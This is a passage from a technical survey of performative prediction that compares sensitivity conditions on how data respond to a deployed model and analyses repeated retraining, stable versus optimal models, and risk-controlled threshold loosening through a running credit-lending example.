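In exchange, the condition on the data is much stricter. The divergence is infinite if one distribution gives positive probability to values that have zero probability under the other. When applicants lower their reports by 0.1 to get under the cutoff, nobody reports a score just above it. If the lender raises the cutoff even slightly, some applicants start to report those scores, and χ² is infinite. This population therefore fails the condition, even though it satisfies the total-variation condition with L = 1.

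Mofakhami and colleagues describe a behaviour that does satisfy the condition, which they call "resample-if-rejected". The model rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk, between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant draws new features at random from the original population. In their simulation on credit data, applicants redraw only features that are easy to change, such as the number of open credit lines, and keep others, such as monthly income. Nobody reports a value that was impossible before, and ε_χ = 1/δ. At δ = 0.9 this is only 1.1, but the model then rejects every applicant with a probability of at least 90%. At δ = 0.1 it is 10. Applicants who redraw at random also aren't aiming for particular values, unlike Garmaise's borrowers.

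They also show that Wasserstein distance can't simply replace chi-squared in their theorem. In their counterexample, the whole population sits at a single point whose position depends on the model. The map from model to population satisfies the Wasserstein condition, with ε as small as one likes, but retraining alternates between two models forever.

The condition suits graded predictions better than a cutoff. Suppose f is the approval decision, coded as 0 or 1, and scores are spread evenly. Moving the cutoff by h then changes the decision for a share h of applicants, so ‖f − f′‖² = h and ‖f − f′‖ = √h. The risk bound is now proportional to √h, so it gives no finite γ. Mofakhami and colleagues say that many applications need to account for people responding to decisions rather than predictions, but leave that case to future work.

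### Sensitivity of the losses themselves

A rule's risk depends on the data only through the losses, so Li and colleagues place their condition there. For any function g of a case, let D_g(λ) be the distribution of g(z) when z comes from D(λ). They call the distribution map (γ, p, g)-sensitive if

W_p(D_g(λ₁), D_g(λ₂)) ≤ γ · |λ₁ − λ₂|,

where W_p is a version of Wasserstein distance that averages the p-th power of the distances moved and then takes the p-th root. They take g to be the loss, g(z) = ℓ(z; λ), and require the condition for every rule λ. With p = 1 the bound on the risk is immediate, because two averages can't differ by more than the W₁ distance between the distributions.

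For a yes/no loss, this condition is equivalent to the inequality it is used to prove. Every loss is 0 or 1, so two loss distributions can differ only in their share of 1s, and that share is the risk. The condition is therefore the weakest assumption that could work, since it excludes only populations for which the inequality fails. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and someone still has to find a value for γ, for example from a density cap.

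Whether the condition holds can depend on the choice of p. For yes/no losses, W₂ is the square root of the difference in risk, so the condition with p = 2 fails if the risk changes steadily with the threshold. Larger values of p are useful for risk measures that put extra weight on the worst losses, but p = 1 can be enough for these too. For the average of the worst 10% of losses, Li and colleagues show that a margin covering 10γ per unit of threshold suffices. Their upper limit on γ is 0.205 on credit data where 6.4% of people become seriously delinquent, so the margin there has to cover 2.05 per unit of threshold.

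### Which condition implies which

If no two cases are farther apart than some diameter d, then, as Li and Wai point out,

W₁ ≤ d · TV ≤ (d/2) · √χ².

The first inequality holds because nobody can move farther than d. On bounded data, chi-squared sensitivity therefore implies total-variation sensitivity, which implies Wasserstein sensitivity, provided all three measure the change in the rule the same way. On unbounded data, total-variation sensitivity does not imply Wasserstein sensitivity, because one applicant in a thousand could overstate savings by any amount. The reverse implications fail even on bounded data. If applicants share a score that drifts with the threshold, the Wasserstein condition holds but the total-variation condition does not. The chi-squared condition fails when applicants move into an empty range of scores, even though the total-variation condition still holds.

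Each of the three, together with its requirement on the loss, implies Li and colleagues' condition with p = 1. The reverse implication fails here too. For example, if every applicant changed their phone number and the lender's rule ignored phone numbers, the total variation distance could be 1 while no loss changed.

Wasserstein sensitivity is thus the weakest of the three assumptions about bounded data, but it asks the most of the loss.

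| What the analyst limits | Loss needed | Bound on the risk, per unit of change in the rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance, by ε | Slope at most G in the data | Gε | Yes/no loss with applicants near the cutoff |
| Total variation, by L | Between 0 and B | BL | A group with one shared value that drifts |
| Chi-squared, by ε_χ (change measured in predictions) | Between 0 and B, or finite standard deviation | (B/2)√ε_χ for a bounded loss | Applicants report values nobody reported before |
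| W₁ distance between losses, by γ | Finite average | γ | γ has to come from somewhere else |

### Applicants who aim exactly at the cutoff

Whether a real population meets any of these conditions depends on how individuals respond to the rule. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines the usual model, in which everyone knows the rule exactly and changes their features only if approval is worth the effort. In this model nobody changes their features more than necessary, so each person either moves exactly to the cutoff or stays put.

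Suppose the lender's applicants again have uniform true scores that equal their probability of default, and anyone whose true score is up to 0.1 above the cutoff lowers their report just far enough to reach it. At a cutoff of 0.401, a tenth of all applicants report exactly 0.401, and the lender's risk is 0.501²/2, or about 0.1255. The lender then tests a cutoff of 0.400 on these data. That cutoff would reject everyone who reported 0.401, so the risk appears to fall to 0.080. But when the lender deploys it, applicants with true scores between 0.400 and 0.500 report 0.400, and the risk is 0.125.

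A change of 0.001 in the cutoff produced a forecast error of 0.045, and a change of 0.0001 would produce nearly the same error, so neither γ nor L is finite for this population. The Wasserstein condition holds with ε = 0.2, but it doesn't help with a yes/no loss. The performative risk is still smooth here. It equals (c + 0.1)²/2 for cutoffs up to 0.9, because the pile and the cutoff move together. So the risk can change smoothly without a finite γ, but a lender that has only the old data can't use this without knowing how its applicants behave.

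Even the Wasserstein condition fails for some measures of effort. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider people whose features are uniform between 0 and 1, who want to reach a cutoff from below, and for whom moving from x to y takes |x² − y²| units of effort. Approval is worth 1 unit. At a cutoff of 1, moving is worthwhile for everyone. At a cutoff of 1 + h, it is worthwhile for a person at x only if (1 + h)² − x² ≤ 1, so everyone below √(2h + h²) gives up and stays near 0. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.005 makes 10% of people give up and shifts the feature distribution by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.1, twenty times the change in the cutoff. Raising it to 1.00005 makes 1% give up, and the ratio is about two hundred. The ratio grows without bound as the rise shrinks, because everyone who starts near 0 needs almost the same effort to reach the cutoff, so a tiny rise makes many of them give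 up at once.

The evidence that people pile up exactly at a cutoff is mixed. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that credit scores in 2003 had a continuous distribution even though lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump where the site rounds to the next half star, although some restaurants post fake reviews. In the Kenyan app experiment, participants who saw the scoring formula tended to move in the right direction, but with a lot of variation, and those who didn't see it often moved the wrong way. New York's high school exit exams did show sharp jumps at the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own students' scores, and the jumps vanished after grading reforms. Garmaise's borrowers, who reported their own assets, also bunched. Piles seem to form when people can set the number directly, so a lender that relies on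 self-reported figures would have more reason to worry about them than one that uses a bureau score.

### A Lipschitz map with no stable rule

Smooth movement of the data doesn't guarantee that a stable rule exists either. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in any mixture of people who aim exactly at the cutoff and people who never change their features, no threshold is even locally stable, meaning that none is a local minimum or stationary point of the error on the data it produces. The data can still move smoothly in such a mixture, since the distribution map is Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance when features are uniform and the cost of effort is linear.

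Suppose the lender wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and considers rejecting an applicant who would have repaid as bad as approving one who defaults. If applicants reported honestly, its best cutoff would be 0.5.

- If the cutoff is below 0.5, the only people who report scores just above it are honest applicants, because everyone else in that range has moved to the cutoff. Most of these honest applicants would repay, so the lender does better on its current data by loosening.
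- If the cutoff is 0.5 or higher, the pile at the cutoff consists of people whose true scores are above it. Most of them will default, so the lender does better by tightening just enough to exclude the pile.

No cutoff passes both tests. If every applicant were strategic, the range just above a strict cutoff would be empty, so the lender would gain nothing by loosening it slightly, and a stable cutoff could exist. In a simulation with 100,000 people, retraining converged when everyone was strategic but oscillated when even 1% were not. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem on stable points doesn't apply here because it requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, and a count of mistakes is neither.

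In the noisy response model proposed by Jagadeesan and colleagues, each person reacts optimally to a slightly wrong cutoff, equal to the true one plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Some people overshoot and others fall short and fail, so they don't pile up at the true cutoff. The model puts the error in the cutoff people aim for, rather than in their final features, so that nobody spends more on a change than approval is worth.

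The distribution map is then Lipschitz in total variation, with L = 1/(2σ). Moving the cutoff by h shifts the distribution of perceived cutoffs by h, and two normal distributions with standard deviation σ whose means are h apart have a total variation distance of at most h/(2σ). People's responses are a function of their features and perceived cutoff, and applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them.

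For a yes/no loss this gives γ = 1/(2σ), which is finite but not necessarily small. If applicants' guesses have a standard deviation of σ = 0.05 on a score from 0 to 1, γ is 10, and a cutoff change of 0.01 could in principle move the risk by 0.10. Lowering γ to 1 would require σ = 0.5, and applicants would then barely know where the cutoff is. The true sensitivity may well be lower, since the proof doesn't use the fact that only people near the cutoff respond.

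Noise also restores stable rules in a weak sense. The decoupled risk now has a slope with respect to the rule, and that slope varies continuously with both the rule and the data. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this is enough for a locally stable point to exist, and that under mild assumptions such a point still exists when some people never change their features. Local stability is weaker than performative stability because a quite different rule might do better on the same data, even though small adjustments bring no first-order gain.

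The assumed model of behaviour also affects the optimal rule. Within a broad class of such models, assuming that people best respond exactly gives the strictest optimal cutoff. A lender that overestimates how precisely its applicants respond will therefore demand more of good borrowers than it needs to.

### Bounds that don't assume smoothness

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, make no assumption about how smoothly the data respond. They compare a classifier's error on the population that supplied its training data with its error on the population that it produces. Their general upper bound adapts a standard result on moving a model between populations:

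new error ≤ old error + J + ½d.

J is the lowest total error that any single rule in the class achieves on the two populations. The term d is twice the largest change, from one population to the other, in how often two rules in the class disagree. If a lender's rules are score cutoffs, two rules disagree about the applicants who score between their cutoffs, so ½d is the largest change in the share of applicants in any one interval of scores. This quantity is never larger than the total variation distance, because it leaves out changes that don't affect how often any two rules in the class disagree.

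J can make the bound too loose to be useful. In the example where applicants lower their reports by 0.1, suppose the lender raises its cutoff from 0.40 to 0.45. If errors include good borrowers whom it rejects, the new cutoff has an error of 0.25 on the old data and 0.2525 on the new. The theorem guarantees only that the error on the new data is at most 0.80. The data term ½d is only 0.05, but J is 0.50 because no rule in this example can have an error below 0.25 on either population. J would be just as large if the data hadn't moved. The bound is useless for a small change in a noisy problem, though it could be informative when one classifier is very accurate on both populations.

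The lower bound compares how much the share of people who default changes between the populations with how much the share the classifier predicts will default changes. If the first change is larger, the classifier's error on at least one of the populations must be at least half the difference between the two changes.

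## When does repeated retraining settle, and how good is the result?

The lender from the first example earns 0.3 on each loan and loses 1 on each default. It starts with a cutoff of 0.40 and retrains once a year, each time choosing the best cutoff for its current applicants. The best cutoff on data produced under cutoff c is c′ = 0.75 − 0.5c. The cutoffs therefore run 0.40, 0.55, 0.475, 0.5125, 0.494 and so on, and their distance from the stable cutoff of 0.5 halves every year.

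Perdomo and colleagues prove when this happens for a general model. They assume that the distribution map has Wasserstein sensitivity ε, that the loss is strongly convex with constant m, and that its gradient changes by at most b per unit of change in either the model or the case. Write M(θ) for the model that retraining returns on data produced by θ. Then

‖M(θ) − M(θ′)‖ ≤ (εb/m) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If εb/m is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εb/m.

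### Why the distance shrinks

The proof compares the data distributions produced by two models, θ and θ′, which are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart in Wasserstein distance. The gradient of the loss changes by at most b per unit of change in a data point, so the average gradient at any fixed model differs by at most εb‖θ − θ′‖ between the two distributions.

M(θ′) is the best model for the data from θ′, so the average gradient there is zero on those data. On the data from θ, it is therefore at most εb‖θ − θ′‖ in size. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least m per unit of distance from the minimiser, so M(θ′) is within εb‖θ − θ′‖/m of M(θ), which is the claim. If the best model lies at the edge of the permitted range, a slightly longer argument gives the same result.

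Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so substituting it for θ′ shows that each round of retraining shrinks the distance to it by the factor εb/m. The distance between successive models shrinks by the same factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem they converge to a stable model, which proves that one exists.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the lender's problem, because the loss on a single applicant jumps at the cutoff. But the average loss is smooth, and the same steps work. If the cutoff that produced the data rises by 0.1, every default probability rises by 0.02, and the slope of the average loss rises by the same amount. That slope also rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in the cutoff being evaluated, so the best cutoff falls by 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, half the size of the original change.

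How soon retraining settles depends heavily on the factor by which each round multiplies the distance to the stable point. Reducing that distance from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 7 rounds at a factor of 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. A lender that needs a year to see how its loans perform could wait 44 years at a factor of 0.9.

These figures also assume unlimited data in every round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires εb/m to be below ½ and a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of variables. For ten features and an outcome, halving the final error multiplies the required sample by about 2¹¹, or 2,048.

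### How retraining can fail

Suppose applicants respond more strongly, so that the default probability is 0.4x + 0.5c instead of 0.4x + 0.2c. The best response is now c′ = 0.75 − 1.25c. A stable cutoff still exists at one third, but repeated retraining moves the lender away from it, through cutoffs of 0.40, 0.25, 0.44, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.13. The lender eventually alternates between a cutoff of 0.75, where it loses about 0.17 per applicant, and approving nobody.

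Perdomo and colleagues give an example of failure for each assumption in their theorem:

- **The data jump.** The loss is (y − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces the outcome 1, and a model that predicts 1 produces the outcome 0, so retraining alternates between them. No stable model exists.
- **The loss is convex but not strongly convex.** The loss is byθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. Without curvature, the best model is always at one end of the range, and retraining flips between −1 and 1 from any starting point except 0. This happens however small ε is.
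- **The gradient jumps.** A strongly convex loss with a kink can send retraining back and forth between 2 and −1/(2ε), again for any positive ε.
- **The response is too strong.** The loss is (y − θ)², for which b = m, and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1 the model grows by 1 every round and no stable model exists. With ε = 2 it gives 1, 3, 7, 15, although −1 is stable.

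The last example shows that loosening the limit εb/m < 1 requires additional assumptions. These examples show that retraining can fail when an assumption does not hold, but it often works anyway.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 cases from a public credit dataset, about 45% of them defaults. A simulated bank fitted a logistic regression, and applicants then changed three of their ten features: use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. Each applicant moved these features from x to x − εθ, where θ holds the model's coefficients for them. The default outcomes stayed the same.

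Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, it settled close to the optimal model at a small ε and oscillated at a large one.

The theorem explains little of this success. The bank's regularisation penalty gave m ≈ 0.054, and b was at least 2, so the theorem applies only if ε is below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met that condition. Features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 a coefficient of 1 makes applicants move a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which a lender would hardly notice. Taking a single gradient step between deployments also converged when ε was small, although none of the tested values met the theorem's condition for that method.

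At the other extreme, ε = 80, a coefficient of 0.1 would move a feature by 8 standard deviations. A plot of the bank's loss through successive rounds at this value separates the effect of fitting from the effect of the applicants' response. The simulation is good evidence that the theorem is conservative, but it provides little evidence of how strongly real applicants respond.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

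Repeated retraining can settle on a rule that performs worse than the original. At its starting cutoff of 0.40, the lender earns 0.056 per applicant, close to the most it can earn. The first retraining picks a cutoff that would earn 0.0605 on the existing data, but it earns 0.044 once applicants adjust. After many more rounds, earnings settle at 0.050, so this lender would have earned more by keeping its original cutoff.

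Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Gε/m,

where G is the most that the loss on a case can change per unit of change in the case. To see why, call the distance d and imagine moving from the stable model to the optimal one. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes this raise the risk by at least (m/2)d². The change in the data can lower the risk by at most Gεd. Since the optimal model has no higher risk than the stable one, (m/2)d² can't exceed Gεd, and dividing by d gives the bound.

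For the lender, m is 0.4 and the risk sensitivity γ, which plays the role of Gε, is 0.2. This gives a bound of 1, the width of the whole range of cutoffs, while the true distance is 0.125. Using the local slope at the optimal cutoff, 0.075, in place of γ lowers the bound to 0.375, but the lender would need to know the optimal cutoff to calculate that slope.

Miller and colleagues show that a stable model can have the highest risk of any model. In their example, the data consist of a single value z = εθ, and the loss is −bθz + (m/2)θ². The performative risk is (m/2 − εb)θ², and the only stable model is θ = 0. If ε lies between m/(2b) and m/b, retraining converges to 0, where the risk is highest.

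With b = m = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, a developer who starts at θ = 1 has a risk of −0.25, the lowest possible after deployment. Retraining moves θ to 0.75, which lowers the risk on existing data to −0.281. Once the new model is deployed, the risk rises to −0.141, and after another round it is −0.079. Each round reduces the risk on existing data but increases the risk after deployment. With a wide enough range of models, the total increase can be as large as one likes.

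Stability can also be completely uninformative about a model's risk. In another of their examples, the outcome is random and its mean equals the model's prediction. Every model is then stable, so retraining never changes it, but the models' risks under squared error differ widely.

### Looking for the optimum directly

Finding the optimal model is much easier if the performative risk is convex, because any local minimum is then a global minimum. Miller and colleagues add one condition, mixture dominance, to the earlier ones. It requires the decoupled risk to be convex in its first argument, the model that produced the data. That is, for any fixed rule, the risk on data produced by a blend of two models is no higher than the same blend of the risks on each model's data.

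For a single threshold, the curvature of the performative risk is the sum of the decoupled risk's curvatures in its two arguments, plus twice a cross term that measures how the rule slope changes as the data move. Mixture dominance makes the curvature in the data argument nonnegative. The curvature in the rule argument is at least m, and the cross term is at least −εb. The total is at least m − 2εb, so the performative risk is convex if ε ≤ m/(2b). This limit is half the sensitivity that the retraining theorem allows, and the example in which retraining finds the worst model shows that it can't be raised in general.

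It can be raised in particular cases. The lender's cross term is positive, so a stronger response makes its risk more convex. With the strong response that kept retraining from settling, the performative risk is 0.7c² − 0.3c, which is convex and has its minimum at a cutoff of 0.214, where the lender earns 0.032 per applicant. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for some losses when the model shifts or stretches the data linearly. For example, if a forecast of an election margin shifts the margin in proportion to the model's parameters, the average squared error is convex however large the shift.

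Even a convex risk is hard to minimise without knowing how the data respond. One option is to deploy slightly perturbed models and estimate the slope of the risk from the results. With d parameters, getting within Δ of the lowest risk this way takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples. Miller and colleagues instead estimate the linear shift in the data from a set of randomly chosen deployments, then minimise the risk on simulated data. This takes on the order of d/Δ samples when the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters. If d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples rather than a million, ignoring constants.

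In Miller and colleagues' credit simulation, the estimated-shift method converged after a few thousand samples, while the perturbation method hadn't fully converged after a million. Both reached significantly higher accuracy than gradient methods that look for a stable point, even at ε = 0.0001. The researchers take this as evidence against stable points, which seems doubtful because applicants hardly respond at ε = 0.0001, so the stable and optimal models should be almost the same. Slow convergence of the gradient methods may better explain the difference in accuracy.

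### Ruling out models without deploying them

Jagadeesan and colleagues do not require the risk to be convex. They measure success by performative regret, which is the difference between the deployed model's risk and the lowest performative risk, summed over all deployments. A lender that retrains until it reaches 0.5 adds 0.00625 per applicant to its regret every year from then on, so the total grows without limit.

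Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm uses the performative confidence bounds from earlier to discard a model without deploying it if even its most favourable estimate is worse than a result already achieved. Suppose the lender whose applicants respond more weakly earns 0.056 per applicant at a cutoff of 0.40 and has records from a year at 0.80, when it lost 0.016 per applicant. On those records, a cutoff of 0.60 would have earned 0.012. With γ = 0.2, the applicants' response to a cutoff 0.20 lower can add at most 0.04, for a total of at most 0.052. That is less than 0.056, so the lender can reject 0.60 without trying it.

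The same calculation excludes every cutoff from 0.59 to 0.80. If the lender had kept only its earnings figure from that year, it would have to use K + γ = 0.5 and could exclude cutoffs only down to 0.66.

After T deployments, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Gε)^(d/(d+2)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the "zooming dimension", which is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are close to optimal. As in the confidence bounds, the loss slope K plays no part, and if the data don't respond at all, only the √T term remains.

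Because of this exponent, halving the average regret takes about 8 times as many deployments when d = 1, but about 4,096 times as many when d = 10. The method could suit a patient lender with one cutoff to choose, but it isn't a realistic way to tune a model with many parameters.

### Stability without continuity

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop every assumption about how the population responds. The distribution map needn't be Lipschitz or even continuous. They get this by changing what has to be stable. Instead of one model, they consider a mixture μ, from which the developer picks a model at random for each use. The mixture is stable if

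average of R(θ, θ) ≤ average of R(θ, θ′) for every fixed θ′,

where both averages are over models θ drawn from μ. In words, no single model would have done better on the pooled data that the mixture produces. The individual models may still be poor choices for their own data.

An online algorithm updates its model after each new case. Its ordinary regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the cases that actually arrived. Performative regret, by contrast, accounts for the different cases another model would have produced. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an algorithm's ordinary regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the uniform mixture of its T models is stable up to an error of regret/T, on average over the samples.

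The proof uses the fact that, in each round, the algorithm receives one case drawn from the data its current model produces. On that case, the loss of the current model, or of any fixed rival, equals its risk on that data plus an error that averages zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. So, in expectation, the mixture's average disadvantage against the rival is the algorithm's regret divided by T. Continuity is unnecessary because the proof does not involve comparing the data from one model with the data from another.

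Retraining on only the latest data doesn't qualify, but retraining on all past data does if the loss is strongly convex and its gradient is bounded. In the example with no stable model, retraining from 0 on all past data gives 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½, which happens to be optimal. Keeping old data also helps the lender whose applicants respond strongly. Its cutoffs become 0.40, 0.25, 0.344, 0.336, 0.334, and settle at the stable value of one third instead of swinging more and more widely.

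The loss must still be bounded, and an algorithm with slowly growing regret must exist for it. For convex losses with bounded gradients, gradient descent is enough, and the error shrinks like 1/√T, or like (log T)/T with strong convexity. The theorem also requires the algorithm to be deterministic, which rules out using a plain count of mistakes as the loss. An adversary who sees each yes/no prediction first can make all of them wrong, while either always saying yes or always saying no would be right at least half the time. So the result doesn't apply to the lender in the previous section who minimises mistakes and never finds a stable cutoff.

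To explain why continuity may fail, Farina and Perdomo use the example of Wisconsin's public schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the score below which schools intervene. But the distribution as a whole need not jump. If scores are well spread out, moving the cutoff slightly changes the treatment of only a few students. Computation may be a better reason to use mixtures. Farina and Perdomo cite a result that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εb/m exceeds 1, even when the loss and the distribution map are well behaved. This puts the problem in the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

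The theorem also covers cases where the data depend on the whole history of deployments and cases where several developers affect one another's data. An earlier result for several developers required the square root of the sum of their squared factors εb/m to be below 1. Four lenders with a factor of 0.5 each would fail that condition.

But a stable mixture can be very good or very bad. In the example where retraining finds the worst model, with b = m = 1 and ε = 0.75, a mixture that uses only θ = 0 is stable and has the highest possible risk. A mixture that uses −1 and 1 equally often has the lowest possible risk, −0.25. It is also stable, because no fixed model has an average loss below 0 on the mixture's pooled data. Farina and Perdomo leave open what would make stable solutions optimal.

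### When only part of the data responds

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) assume that a share w of the data comes from a source the model doesn't affect, such as applicants who know nothing about the cutoff, and that the remaining 1 − w responds as before. They prove that the retraining factor falls to (1 − w)εb/m and that the guaranteed curvature of the performative risk rises to m − 2(1 − w)εb. If 30% of the strongly responding lender's applicants ignored the cutoff, its factor would fall from 1.25 to 0.875, so retraining on the latest data would converge.

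The outside source may change, for instance in a recession, and this moves the stable point. If the stable point moves by at most Δ per round and the retraining factor is r, the deployed model eventually stays within about Δ/(1 − r) of the current stable point. For Δ = 0.01, that distance is 0.02 at r = 0.5 and 0.1 at r = 0.9.

Lee and Zrnic simulated this with data on 30,000 credit card customers. A larger share of data from the outside source brought retraining closer to the performance of the stable models when that source stayed fixed, but worsened the results when they redrew it at random every round. Their measure compares the deployed model with the current stable one, though, so a lender using a cutoff of 0.40 would score better than one using the stable cutoff of 0.5.

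Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes a more optimistic argument about strong feedback. Suppose the average outcome for a person with features x is a·f(x) + k·h(x), where h is the deployed prediction and f is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. If the developer minimises squared error plus a penalty of ρ times the squared prediction, each round replaces h with

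(a·f + k·h)/(1 + ρ).

This converges to a multiple of f whenever |k| is below 1 + ρ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any amount of feedback. With a = 0.1, k = 2 and ρ = 4, the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each round, and the limit is about 0.033f. The predictions are far too small, but they rank people by the stable signal.

Without the penalty, the only stable predictor in this case is −0.1f, which ranks everyone in exactly the wrong order. It is still correct on the data it produces, since 0.1f + 2(−0.1f) = −0.1f. When positive feedback is strong, a developer may therefore do better with a penalised model that isn't stable under the original loss.

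Since the update is linear, a lender can calculate the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. The lender with the weaker response moved from 0.40 to 0.55 and then to 0.475. The second change was −0.5 times the first, so the changes stop at (0.55 + 0.5 × 0.40)/1.5 = 0.5, and the lender could have skipped the remaining rounds. This works only if the response is linear and doesn't drift, and sampling noise would make the estimate less precise.

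Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of each new training set is real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by 10% each round, so it halves in about seven rounds. If developers keep all the old data and add new text in the same proportions, the gap after t rounds eventually shrinks only like t^(−0.1), so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold for the gap to halve. Keeping old data steadied the lender whose cutoffs swung too far, but here it slows a process that would have converged anyway. Both results assume unlimited samples, so they leave out the errors from training on a finite amount of generated text.

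A video platform may need only a correct ranking, but a lender with a fixed profit margin has to know whether an applicant's chance of default is above or below 30%. Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback varies between people. With ρ = 1, an applicant with a stable signal of 0.20 and feedback of 0.9 ends up with a prediction of 0.18, while one with a signal of 0.25 and feedback of 0.5 ends up with 0.17, so the lender would treat the safer applicant as the riskier one.

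## How can a threshold be loosened without the risk ever passing its limit?

Repeated retraining looks for the threshold that does best on the current data, and it can deploy some poor ones along the way. But if a lender's regulator or board limits the share of bad loans, every threshold the lender deploys has to stay within that limit, even one it keeps for only a year. Li and colleagues designed Performative Risk Control to meet this requirement. The lender starts with a threshold strict enough to be safe, then loosens it step by step, collecting new data after each step.

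In every round, the lender deploys its current threshold λ, waits for applicants to respond, and draws n labelled cases from the resulting population. On these cases it computes R̂(λ, λ′), the average loss that each candidate threshold λ′ would have had. It then moves to the loosest λ′ for which

R̂(λ, λ′) + u + τ · (λ − λ′) ≤ α.

The confidence width u allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for how applicants will respond to the move, which the current data can't reflect. The last term grows with the size of the move, and its slope τ, the safety parameter, must be at least the risk sensitivity γ. If no looser threshold passes the test, the lender keeps the current one. It stops adjusting the threshold for good once a move is no larger than a preset minimum, Δλ.

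### The lender's cutoffs, round by round

One example is the lender whose applicants lower their reported scores by 0.1 whenever that gets them a loan. Its risk at a cutoff c is (c + 0.1)²/2, though the lender doesn't know this formula. It sets a limit of α = 0.15 and knows from experience that a cutoff of 0.20 is safe. In this example, the lender has so much data that u is zero, and it uses τ = 1, the smallest value that works for this population over the whole range of cutoffs.

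At a cutoff of 0.20, everyone with a true score up to 0.30 has a loan, and the risk is 0.045. On these data, any cutoff c′ above 0.30 would have a risk of c′²/2. The lender solves c′²/2 + (c′ − 0.20) = 0.15 and raises the cutoff to 0.304. Once applicants adjust, the risk is 0.082, and the lender repeats the calculation.

| Deployed cutoff | Risk after applicants respond | Room left below 0.15 | Next cutoff |
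|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.304 |
| 0.304 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.372 |
| 0.372 | 0.112 | 0.038 | 0.411 |
| 0.411 | 0.130 | 0.020 | 0.430 |
| 0.430 | 0.141 | 0.009 | 0.440 |

The cutoffs approach 0.448, where the risk equals the limit of 0.15, and never pass it. If the lender had relied on its first data alone, it would have solved c′²/2 = 0.15 and moved directly to a cutoff of 0.548. Once applicants respond, the risk at that cutoff is 0.210, which is 40% over the limit.

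From the second move on, each new cutoff falls in the empty stretch of scores just above the old one, so the old data don't affect the size of the move, which is the remaining room divided by τ. Measuring the risk again after every move protects the lender, because the room in the next round then reflects how applicants actually behaved.

Li and colleagues prove a slightly stronger bound for this kind of behaviour than their procedure uses. If nobody can lower a score by more than s, the response to a move can't raise the risk by more than γs, however large the move. With s = 0.1, the lender could cap its margin for the response at 0.1, and its first move would reach 0.316 instead of 0.304. The cap helps little here because it makes no difference to moves smaller than 0.1.

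### Why every step is safe

Suppose the lender moves from λ to a looser λ′. The definition of γ limits how much the response can add:

R(λ′) ≤ R(λ, λ′) + γ(λ − λ′).

If the sample average is within u of the true R(λ, λ′), then the update rule ensures that R(λ, λ′) ≤ α − τ(λ − λ′). Putting the two together gives

R(λ′) ≤ α − (τ − γ)(λ − λ′) ≤ α,

because τ is at least γ. The rule also keeps R(λ, λ′) itself below α, so the lender is within its limit on the day it deploys the new threshold, before anyone has responded. If only some applicants have responded so far, the population is a blend of the old and new ones. The risk on the blend is an average of two figures that are both below the limit.

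A confidence bound holds for a threshold chosen in advance, but in the middle step the lender picks λ′ after looking at the data. If the lender searches thousands of thresholds for one that passes a test, it may find one that passes only because the sample happened to look good there.

The proof avoids this problem by requiring that, on any fixed data, the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Replacing the estimate in the lender's test with the true risk and dropping the confidence width gives R(λ, λ″) + τ(λ − λ″). This quantity falls steadily as λ″ gets stricter, so it equals α at a single threshold, λ*. Because λ* depends on the population and not on the sample, the confidence bound applies to it. The estimated version of the test also gets easier to pass as the threshold gets stricter, so the lender can choose a threshold looser than λ* only if λ* itself passed. That would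 require the sample average at λ* to be below the true risk by at least u. One confidence bound, at λ*, is therefore enough, however many thresholds the lender considers.

The guarantee also has to cover every round at once. If there are at most N rounds, the lender allows each of them a failure probability of δ/N, so that the chance of any failure is at most δ. This is cheaper than it sounds. With Hoeffding's inequality, the confidence width is

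u = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ),

and at δ = 10%, going from 10 rounds to 1,000 makes it only 37% wider. In the analysis of gradual domain adaptation, sampling errors added up from one step to the next. Here they don't, since the lender estimates the risk afresh each time and carries nothing forward from earlier estimates.

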